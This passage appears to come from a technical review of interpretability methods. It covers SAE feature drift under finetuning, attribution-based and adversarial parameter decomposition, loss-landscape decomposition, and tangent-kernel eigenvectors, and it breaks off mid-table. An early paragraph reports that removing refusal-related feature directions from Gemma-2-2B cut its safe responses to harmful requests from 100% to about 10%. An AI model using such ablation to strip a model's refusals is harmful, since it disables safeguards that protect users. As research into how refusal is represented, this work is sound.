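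*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, suggested that finetuning mainly "re-weights" old features and adds a few new ones. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models. The base models' SAEs left about 5% more variance unexplained on conversations than on ordinary text, and another 2–3% when applied to the chat models. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

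To study refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. The researchers then built a direction from each list and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's. The features that control refusal were already in the base model's dictionary, but their activity there did not show that they would control refusal after finetuning.

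Good reconstruction can therefore hide large changes in which features are active, and so can raw activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, finetuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared its activations and SAE features before and after. The largest change came from MultiNLI, the sentence-inference task also known as MNLI:

| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of SAE features |
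|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Some of this contrast may come from the SAE's thresholds. A feature just above its threshold can switch off after a tiny change in the activations, so the SAE may exaggerate small movements. Chopra also found that finetuning disturbed features unrelated to the task.

Updating the SAE after each round of training does not always solve the problem. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on text that each model had generated in the previous round, and compared them with copies trained on real text. The original SAEs fitted the models trained on synthetic text worse and worse, although Gemma's early layer changed little. Training the SAEs further removed most of the extra reconstruction error. In Pythia, however, classifiers limited to the few best features still did worse than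 in the comparison model, while classifiers using every feature did about as well, so the information was still there but had spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind, and the experiment included only one training run of each type per model.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified, linear SAE. Let the columns of W be its dictionary, at right angles to one another, and let Q be a rotation. The rotated dictionary W·Q gives the same reconstruction, because

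(W·Q)·(W·Q)ᵀ = W·Q·Qᵀ·Wᵀ = W·Wᵀ

But the feature activations change from z to Qᵀ·z, which can spread a concept from one feature across many. A label that was correct before training may then no longer describe its feature, even though the reconstruction is as good as before.

Other methods describe the change that training makes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both the base and finetuned models so that researchers can see which concepts shifted or appeared. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) fits transcoders to the difference between a mathematics model and a version of it trained to reason at length. Between 0.1 and 10 active features, averaged over layers and tokens, were enough to imitate the reasoning model closely. However, the method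 captures only changes in the feedforward layers, not those in attention.

Both methods need the finetuned model, so they can explain the effects of finetuning but not predict them. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tries to predict, without any finetuning, how well training in one domain will carry over to others, using SAE features from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

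## Components found in the parameters

Apollo Research proposed decomposing the weights directly to avoid the ambiguities of activation dictionaries. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They imagine a network in which weights scattered over several layers store the fact that the sky is blue, and contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements this fact. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the network's predictions about the colour of the sky but not its other behaviour.

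A parameter component is a vector with one entry for each weight in the network, although many entries may be zero. The components add up to the network's weights. APD looks for components such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

APD starts with random components P₁, P₂, … and adjusts them by gradient descent, while the network's own weights, θ, stay fixed. Each round of training has four steps:

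1. Add up the components and compare the sum with the weights. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and ΣP_c.
2. Score every component on every input x. For a network with one output, the score is the size of J(x)·P_c, where J(x) is the Jacobian's row for x. This score, the attribution, is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change without the component.
3. Keep only the k components with the highest scores, add them up, and run the network with the sum as its weights. The minimality loss measures how far the new output is from the original one.
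4. Penalise complexity. For each active component, the simplicity loss adds up |λ|^p over the singular values λ of its weight matrices, with p between 0 and 1. This approximates the rank of the matrices, which is the number of independent directions they use.

APD computes its attribution from the same derivatives as the tangent kernel, but multiplies them by a piece of the existing weights instead of by another input's derivatives. The result measures how much that piece contributes to the network's current output, not how training would change it.

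A network with two weights shows how the losses work together. Let f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ with weights (3, 5), and suppose only one input is nonzero at a time. The components (3, 0) and (0, 5) add up to the weights. On the input (1, 0), their attributions are 3 and 0, and the first component alone gives the correct output of 3. Two copies of (1.5, 2.5) also add up to the weights, but one copy alone gives 1.5 on this input, so the minimality loss penalizes this solution. If both inputs were always nonzero together, a single component (3, 5) would be the better choice, because each input would need one component instead of two. The components therefore depend on the data as well as on the weights.

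Braun and colleagues tested APD on the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes five inputs into two hidden dimensions and then rebuilds them:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

Each column of W holds the weights for one input. Few inputs are active at once, so the network uses only a few columns at a time. The obvious candidates for its true components are therefore five matrices that each keep one column of W and set the rest to zero. Braun and colleagues recovered the directions of these columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between each true column and the best matching component, but the components were about 11% too short. The similarity was 0.996 in a version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, could have found at most two pieces in the five-input network.

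A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 ReLU units, so the functions have to share units. This is a small version of the problem Apollo Research raised for activation dictionaries. APD found a component for each function, and did so again, though less cleanly, when the researchers split the 50 units between two layers. Some components also contained part of a second function.

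APD did not get beyond toy models. Each component has as many entries as the network has parameters, so in the worst case APD's memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The results also depended on careful tuning of settings such as k. APD's attributions use derivatives, so they can be badly wrong where a function has levelled off. If a softmax already gives one option a probability near 1, small changes in the weights barely affect that probability, so the derivative is close to zero even for a component whose removal would change the answer.

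### Random and worst-case ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems later in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first version to work on a complete language model.

Both methods save memory by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

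W ≈ Σ U_c·V_cᵀ

The subcomponent takes the dot product of the vector V_c with the layer's input, multiplies the vector U_c by the result, and adds that to the layer's output. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be stored as 3,840 numbers. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into full components, although Bushnaq and colleagues rarely found this necessary.

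In place of gradient attributions, the methods train a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters at each token position. Its output, the causal importance g, lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to ablate the subcomponent, meaning to remove it wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. To test these estimates, the methods multiply each subcomponent by a mask

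m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a number between 0 and 1, and run the model with the resulting weights. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, whereas one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

SPD draws r at random, so unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination and to any degree. This is stricter than requiring that they be removable all at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other out on some input, removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does. SPD therefore counts both as important.

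Random draws rarely hit on the most damaging combination, however. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random ablation alone, a deliberate search could find permitted ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. VPD therefore includes such a search in its training. Its full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | Formula | What it encourages | Weight |
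|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | D(original output, masked output), with random r | Unimportant parts are removable on average | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with r chosen to maximise D | Unimportant parts are removable in the worst case | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Σ g^p | Few important subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Σ s_c·log₂(1 + s_c) | Each subcomponent has a single job | 0.0001 |
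| Difference penalty | Mean squared difference between W and ΣU_c·V_cᵀ | The pieces add up to the weights | 10,000,000 |

D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. In the fourth row, s_c is the sum of g^p for one subcomponent over all tokens in a batch, and VPD divides both minimality terms by the number of tokens. Any remaining difference between W and the sum of the pieces becomes an extra component, which always counts as unimportant and may also be ablated by the search.

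The frequency term prevents one rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent is fully important on 1,000 tokens of a batch, 500 for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the sum of importances at 1,000, so the importance term does not favor the split. But the frequency term, before division by the number of tokens, falls from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

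### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They then used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. The rest are in the table that converts tokens to and from vectors, which they did not decompose. The researchers provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had some causal importance at each token position.

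The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents at each position, the loss was 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random partial ablation, the loss was 2.84, which corresponds to about 27% of training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features had given a loss corresponding to 10% of GPT-4's training. This comparison favours VPD, which decomposed every layer, but it is fair only if training was similarly efficient for the two models.

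The decomposition did much worse under an intensive search for damaging ablations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. So some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal together.

Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms each add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels. A search could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise would add up to a large error even in a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem in their evaluation by applying the same ablations to a whole batch of texts, so that the search cannot exploit the noise in any single text. They do not know how much robustness to require.

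Many subcomponents are nevertheless easy to interpret. Some of the clearest are in the attention layers, where each of several heads selects earlier tokens to take information from. Researchers usually study the heads one at a time, but VPD found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had shown it.

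Worst-case ablation can also show that an explanation is incomplete. In an online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) examine why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But ablating the worst-case selection of the remaining subcomponents, found by search, lowers the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. An explanation that holds up better under this ablation has 150 subcomponents. Studies that look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces an answer may therefore leave out much of the computation.

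### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest activation-based equivalent to VPD, since they also imitate what a layer does. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers at once, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison was uneven, because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer's output.

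The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output. Some of these received clean activations from the original model, while others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The increases in loss were as follows:

| Method | Same kind of activations as in training | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
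| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

(VPD does not train on one kind in particular, so its two entries are the same.) The best transcoders beat VPD in familiar conditions but failed badly in unfamiliar ones, which suggests they had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each layer. VPD's advantage is therefore reliability, and its apparent lead in economy came largely from the difference in objectives.

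VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, and by one count VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost every available feature. As weaker evidence, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of features for transcoders. But separate VPD runs generally match each other poorly, so few multiple matches would be expected anyway.

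VPD's vectors match poorly between runs that differ only in their random starting point. When the researchers paired each vector in one run with the most similar vector in another, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for VPD's U vectors and 0.52 for its V vectors, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. The training objective may explain much of this gap, since per-layer transcoders trained to match the final output scored 0.44. If a network had one true set of mechanisms and VPD reliably found it, the runs should agree much better. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful.

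### Editing a component by hand

An advantage of describing a model in terms of its weights is that the description shows what to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and barely respond to the same characters elsewhere. They took one of these and replaced its vector U, which determines what the subcomponent adds to the layer's output, with

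−α·u/‖u‖

where u is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and α sets the strength of the edit. (The minus sign is there because the product of V with the layer's input is negative for emoticons.) The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

LoRA finetuning is the obvious alternative to the manual edit. For a given probability of "o", adapters trained on only 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better in both respects. The researchers chose emoticons because the decomposition had found such specialised subcomponents for them, so other behaviours will probably be harder to edit. The decomposition also helped the LoRA adapters by identifying the tokens for their training examples. At present, VPD seems more useful for locating a behaviour than for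 changing it, at least where training examples are easy to get.

### A new paradigm or dictionary learning again?

Braun and colleagues describe APD as "a fundamental shift in mechanistic interpretability", from activations to parameters. One might object that APD is only dictionary learning with weights in place of activations. APD expresses the weights that matter on an input using a few vectors from a list, much as SAEs express an activation using a few directions from a dictionary. Braun and colleagues note that keeping the top k components resembles training a TopK SAE. APD's components are also slightly too small, much as SAE activations are under a sparsity penalty.

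VPD is even closer to a transcoder. Its V and U vectors play much the same roles as a transcoder's encoder and decoder directions, and the researchers label subcomponents much as they label features. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that did not belong with the others, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored very small causal importances.

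One argument for APD is that its components must add up to the network's weights. Suppose a layer applies a linear map to inputs with many dimensions. A transcoder can keep getting sparser by adding ever narrower features, one for each small group of inputs. Braun and colleagues argue that APD would settle on a single component for the whole map, because with extra components the sum would no longer equal the original weights. They also think this gives "feature" a firmer meaning, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination.

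The requirement that components sum to the network's weights is weak by itself, as an example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. The example has one component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as unimportant on all others. A final component, marked as unimportant on every input, makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the real weights. These components add up perfectly and only one is needed per input, but they are a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works.

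Ablating components in arbitrary combinations rules out the lookup table, because restoring some of the supposedly unimportant components would ruin the output. An unimportant component is still part of the weights and acts on the layer's input, so removing it tests whether the network relies on it. This test is uninformative for an inactive SAE feature, which already contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Every combination of components is also a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas a transcoder is a different kind of network from the layer it replaces.

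The case for a new paradigm therefore depends mostly on the ablation test, which VPD passes only when the search is short. VPD differs substantially from SAEs, but researchers use both to explain how the network produces its present outputs, and both favour the explanation with the fewest active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

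### Which component would a dataset change?

A list of parameter components would not necessarily show what finetuning on a given dataset will change, even though the components are pieces of the weights that finetuning edits. None of the losses in APD or VPD depends on that dataset or on the answers it would teach.

The gradient for a single weight matrix makes the gap clear. If a is the layer's input at one token position, and δ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the layer's output there, then the matrix's gradient from that position is δ·aᵀ. The part of a gradient step that lies along a subcomponent U·Vᵀ is proportional to

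−η·(U·δ)·(V·a)

The decomposition reveals the factor V·a, which measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the input. But δ depends on the desired output and on all the later layers. In the network with weights (3, 5), the component (3, 0) is active on the input (1, 0) whatever the desired output is. Training on that input increases the first weight if the desired output is 4, decreases it if the desired output is 2, and leaves it unchanged if the desired output is 3.

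Training can also create a mechanism that matches none of the network's existing components, so a list of those components would not include it. If the weights are (3, 0), the only component is (3, 0), since the network ignores its second input. One gradient step on the input (0, 1) with a desired output of 1 makes the second weight positive, so the network begins to use that input.

A decomposition contains some information about side effects. If the output on an input stays the same however much of a component one removes, the derivative of that output along the component is zero. A small training step that only strengthened or weakened the component would then leave the output unchanged. With a sufficiently robust decomposition, a developer could see which inputs such a step would not affect. However, training can also change the directions of U and V, and the developer would still need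 the gradient to find out which components training on the dataset would change.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose projecting each training gradient onto the subcomponents, which is possible because subcomponents are directions in parameter space. This would let researchers describe a training step as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents, or as creating new ones. The group also suggests applying VPD to the difference in weights before and after finetuning, which would explain a change but not predict it. Both ideas are still future work.

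### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) is an intermediate case. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced it in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025). For each input, L3D measures the difference between the network's output and a reference output, and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, v₁, v₂, …, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any one of these gradients:

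gradient(x) ≈ Σ c_k(x)·v_k

Most coefficients c_k(x) are zero for any given x, so the method resembles a sparse autoencoder that takes gradients as inputs instead of activations.

The network with weights (3, 0) shows how L3D differs from APD. If the data include both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference outputs differ from the network's own, the gradients are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). L3D can therefore find a direction for the second input, even though the network does not yet use that input. But L3D's directions need not add up to the weights, so they do not show how much each contributes to the present output and cannot be used to rebuild the network.

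Chrisman and colleagues recovered the known subnetworks of several toy models almost perfectly. They also moved the weights along individual directions to see whether this affected only the relevant inputs. Applying the method to a transformer and an image-recognition network indicated that it can find interpretable directions in larger models, but there is no known correct answer to compare those directions with.

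L3D describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, but it is meant to find the circuits a network already has, and its reference outputs are not the answers in a training dataset. The choice of reference output matters little in a network with one output, because it changes only the sign and length of the gradient. A language model has thousands of outputs, and the desired answer determines how their gradients combine. Predicting a training step therefore requires the errors on the actual dataset, which a sparse decomposition of training gradients would include.

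## Features found in the tangent kernel

L3D summarises a network's gradients with a small set of directions in parameter space. The tangent kernel holds similar information in a table with one row and one column for each input. Lin looks for features in the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

### What an eigenvector of the kernel is

An eigenvector of the kernel K is a list v, with one number for each input, that K only rescales:

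K·v = λ·v

The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and each number in v is a score for its input. If the network's errors, y − f, are proportional to v, a small gradient step shrinks every error by the same fraction, η·λ. The eigenvector therefore groups inputs by how the step changes their outputs. Outputs for inputs with large scores move in the same direction if the scores share a sign and in opposite directions if they don't, while outputs for inputs with scores near zero barely move.

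The network w₁·w₂·x is a small example. On the inputs 1 and 3, its kernel has the rows (2, 6) and (6, 18). One eigenvector is (1, 3), with an eigenvalue of 20, and the other is (3, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0. A small step can change the two outputs only in the ratio 1 to 3, because the network can only multiply its input by a number, so its output for 3 is always three times its output for 1.

Any pattern of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, and training removes each part at its own speed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the formula for a squared-error loss and a kernel that stays constant. After training for a time t, the remaining error along an eigenvector is

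(initial error)·e^(−η·λ·t)

When η·t = 0.1, training has removed about 86% of the error along an eigenvector with λ = 20, but only about 18% along one with λ = 2. The top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, are therefore the patterns that training changes fastest.

### Why the top eigenvectors might be features

Lin's reason for expecting these patterns to be features comes from a formula for what a network learns. An infinitely wide network that starts with outputs of zero and trains on a squared-error loss ends up computing

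f(x) = K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y

Here X is the set of training inputs, y is the list of desired outputs, and K(x, X) is the list of kernel entries between a new input x and each training input. The formula is kernel regression, which predicts the output for x from its similarity to the training inputs. The theorem uses the kernel from before training. Lin adopts a conjecture that the same formula, with the kernel computed after training, approximates the function of many ordinary networks. If the conjecture holds, the network's function is a sum of contributions from the eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors are a natural way to divide up the function.

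A feature found in the tangent kernel is an eigenvector, which is a list of scores on a dataset, whereas an SAE feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers test whether an eigenvector matches a known property, such as whether the next word is a noun, by comparing its scores with that property on the same inputs. Real features can overlap, as "noun" and "singular" do, and eigenvectors cannot match them all exactly when they do, because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are always at right angles.

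### Versions of the kernel

With N inputs and C outputs, the full kernel has an entry for every combination of a pair of inputs and a pair of outputs. Researchers have to turn it into a square matrix before they can compute eigenvectors. A per-class kernel keeps a single output and has N rows. A flattened kernel has a row for each combination of an input and an output, or N·C rows in total. With 841 inputs and 29 outputs, that is 24,389 rows instead of 841. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead add up the per-class kernels and rescale the sum so every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

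A layerwise kernel includes only the parameters of one layer, which helps to locate a feature in the network. It also reveals how the kernel is related to the activations. Like the gradient of the loss, an output's gradient for one weight matrix at one token position is a product, d·aᵀ. Here a is the activation that the matrix receives, and d is the derivative of the output with respect to what the matrix produces. The kernel entry for two inputs is therefore

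K(x, x′) = (a·a′)·(d·d′)

The entry is large only if the matrix receives similar activations on both inputs and its result affects the output in similar ways. For the last matrix in a network, d is the same on every input, so the per-class kernel is a table of dot products between activations. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of those activations (the patterns in which they vary most), computed without first subtracting the mean. For earlier matrices, each dot product is also multiplied by d·d′, which depends on the later layers.

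Even a layerwise kernel is often too large to build, but Lanczos iteration finds the top eigenvectors without building it. The method needs only the product K·v for a given list v, and K·v equals J·(Jᵀ·v). Each product takes two steps:

1. Weight the outputs by v, add them up, and compute the gradient of the sum. This gives Jᵀ·v, which has one entry per parameter.
2. Compute how fast each output would change if the weights moved along that gradient. This gives K·v.

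Lanczos iteration starts with a random v and repeats these steps, each time keeping only the part of the result that is at right angles to the earlier lists. After a few dozen or a few hundred rounds, the eigenvectors of a small table approximate the top eigenvectors of K well. In Lin's example of a model with 100 million parameters, Lanczos iteration stores lists of 100 million or 100,000 numbers instead of the full Jacobian. Engel and colleagues instead use random projections to compress each gradient to 10,240 numbers.

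### Modular addition

Lin's experiments begin with modular addition, a task whose solution researchers already know. With 29 numbers, the count starts again at 0 after 28, so 20 + 15 gives 6. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which square their inputs, on 70% of the 841 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right, while its accuracy on the other pairs was still 0%. Around the 90th pass through the training data, that accuracy jumped to 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

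The trained network represents numbers as waves, or Fourier features, such as

cos(2π·k·a/29)

for frequencies k from 1 to 14. With the matching sine waves, there are 28 waves for a and another 28 for b. The hidden layer adds waves of a to waves of b and squares the result. This produces waves of a + b, which the output layer uses to find the answer, along with waves of a − b.

After training, the eigenvalues of the kernel fall sharply at two points, which mark off two blocks of 56 eigenvectors. One block matches the waves of a and b, and the other matches those of a + b and a − b. The block sizes again equalled the number of waves when Lin repeated the experiment with 19, 23 and 31 numbers.

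The match is between whole blocks because the eigenvalues within a block are nearly equal, so any rotation of that block's eigenvectors would work as well. To recover individual waves, Lin had to search each block for patterns that change smoothly as a or b increases by one. This search requires knowing how the task is organised, which researchers would not usually know for a language model.

Lin acknowledges that the block for a and b already matches the waves before training. Because of how the network receives the numbers, the kernel of its first layer contains a factor that counts how many numbers two pairs share. This factor stays the same if every number shifts by one, and tables with this symmetry have waves as their eigenvectors. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted from the untrained kernel that the network would use Fourier features. But the untrained kernel doesn't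 depend on the desired answers, so the same block would appear if the network were about to learn subtraction. The block is therefore not evidence that the method finds what a network has learned.

The block for a + b and a − b is better evidence. Its match with the sum waves improves during training, fastest near the onset of grokking, but measuring this requires knowing which waves to look for. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar task could still watch the eigenvalues, but the drop that marks off this block appeared at the same time as grokking, when a test on held-out pairs would also have revealed the change.

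Lin then trained a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, on the same kind of task. A transformer solves it with only a few frequencies, and the random starting weights affect which ones it uses. The table gives results from four more training runs. Each of the last two columns covers one weight matrix and shows how much of a family of waves, at the frequencies the network uses, lies within the top eigenvectors for that matrix.

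| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Frequencies in use | Waves of a and b (feedforward input matrix) | Waves of a + b (final matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 77.2% | 71.0% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 68.1% | 54.5% |

The task treats all frequencies alike, so the data alone cannot explain why the eigenvectors match the few frequencies that each network uses. This makes the transformer result more convincing than the discovery of input waves in the simpler network. The agreement was also closer in the networks that had learned the task better, although four runs are too few to establish a pattern. For the final matrix, principal components of the activations would have given the same result. The feedforward input matrix is a better test of the kernel because the kernel's entries there also include the factor d·d′.

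In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Lin tested the kernel on the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* with 50 features. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the 50th, as one would hope. But the eigenvectors matched almost all the features only after Lin rescaled the kernel to give less weight to each feature's importance in the loss than the theory recommends. It would have been hard to choose the right rescaling without known features to compare with.

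### Grammar in a language model

The last experiment uses Gemma-3-270M, which has 270 million parameters. Lin gave it passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and looked for eigenvectors that indicate the grammar of the next word. The labels covered eight parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, and six other properties, such as past tense.

For each label, Lin compared the best eigenvector with the best of an equal number of principal components of the activations. The score was the probability that a random passage with the label ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In three additional samples of passages, the eigenvectors scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons, and their average advantage over all 41 was about 0.03. In one sample, they scored 0.98 for infinitives, against 0.89 for the principal components, but the two methods scored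 the same for punctuation.

Some eigenvectors are also easy to interpret without labels. In one example from layer 15, the 20 highest-scoring passages all stop just before a noun, which in one case is a proper noun. Lin chose this example because it was especially clear, so it does not show how many eigenvectors are interpretable.

The advantage over principal components is fairly consistent but small. The labels describe the word the model is about to predict, so the test may favour a method that uses derivatives of the output. Lin also chose the passages to represent all eight parts of speech, which probably made these categories easier to find. Principal components are a simple baseline, and a comparison with sparse autoencoders would better test the method's practical value.

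### The objection that kernel models learn no features

The networks that obey the kernel regression formula exactly are infinitely wide, and they learn no features. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post from an online forum, explains why. A network's output is the sum of contributions from every unit in a layer. With 10,000 units, a change of 0.0001 in each contribution is enough to move the output by 1. As the layer gets wider, the change in each unit shrinks towards zero, although the network still learns the task. A unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist already in the random starting weights.

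Earlier training would also do little to help such a network learn a new task, because its kernel would not have changed. A commenter replied that combinations of many units might change noticeably even if single units do not. The post's author accepted that some combinations do, but argued that the fixed kernel still limits what carries over. Learning about eyes in one task would help with another only if eyes had the same relationship to the correct answer in both. The author also cited an experiment in which kernel regression was less accurate than ordinary training, by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on small photographs and 18% on part of ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

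Lin replies that this objection concerns the kernel before training. In a network of ordinary width, training changes the kernel, so a kernel computed afterwards can reflect features that the network has learned. But the theorem covers only networks whose kernel stays constant, so Lin's claim is an empirical conjecture. Researchers have confirmed it in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

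Later work supports the conjecture in a very different kind of network. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) studied a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the elements it contains. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvins. Kernel regression had an average error of 2.24 kelvins with the trained kernel and 21.7 with the untrained one. The untrained kernel is a weak baseline, since the average temperature was 17.5 kelvins and predicting zero for every material would therefore have given a smaller error.

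Kaplan and colleagues also found recognisable groups of materials in the trained kernel. Two dimensions captured 92% of the variation in the kernel's distances between materials, and some clusters in this space matched known families, such as cuprates and iron-based superconductors. The kernel placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂. These compounds have no elements in common, but in both, electrons behave as if unusually heavy, a property that was not among the training labels. Other clusters were hard to name and poorly separated.

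Engel and colleagues tested the conjecture on classifiers. Because a kernel model could match a network's accuracy but make different mistakes, they compared the probabilities that each gave to the correct answer. They found consistent correlations for an image classifier and for BERT, an early language model.

Even if a tangent kernel reproduces a network's predictions, its top eigenvectors may not be the features researchers most want to find. Lim and colleagues trained networks on datasets with misleading shortcuts. In one dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The top eigenvectors reflected the background instead of the bird. A network may use such a shortcut, so the eigenvectors may describe the network accurately, but a large eigenvalue does not mean that a feature will generalise.

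Eigenvalues also depend on how common a feature is. Lim and colleagues proved that, for a linear network trained on clustered data, the eigenvalue of a cluster's direction grows with the cluster's share of the data. Suppose two clusters have centres at right angles, each at distance 1 from the origin, and a variance of 0.1 in every direction. If 95% of the data are in one cluster and 5% in the other, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. A list of top eigenvectors could therefore miss an important behaviour that is rare in the dataset.

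### From features to forecasts

So far, Lin has used the kernel to recover features of a network's present computation, but the same eigenvectors could also help to forecast a training step. If each eigenvector vᵢ has length 1 and e is the list of errors on the training data, with zeros for all other inputs, the predicted change in the outputs is

η·Σ λᵢ·(vᵢ·e)·vᵢ

Suppose the largest term came from an eigenvector for past-tense verbs. We would then forecast that finetuning mainly affects passages where such a verb comes next. Adding all the terms gives the same prediction as η·K·e, so the eigenvectors would make the forecast easier to read but not more accurate. The forecast would depend on the kernel staying roughly constant during finetuning.

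Lin did not test forecasts of this kind. A test would require labeling the eigenvectors before finetuning, predicting which groups of inputs a dataset will affect, and then training the model and comparing the results with the predictions. Influence functions can use the same eigenvectors with different weights, but they do not test whether the labels help.

The closest published test appears to be in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026), which uses the eigenvalues of the kernel but not its eigenvectors. Before finetuning RoBERTa with LoRA, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 training examples. They then calculated its condition number, which is roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Their theory suggests that a lower number should mean better results. When they adapted the same three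 matrices for each of four datasets, the numbers ranked the datasets correctly:

| Dataset | Condition number before finetuning | Accuracy after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2,320 | 73.25% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 451 | 83.60% |
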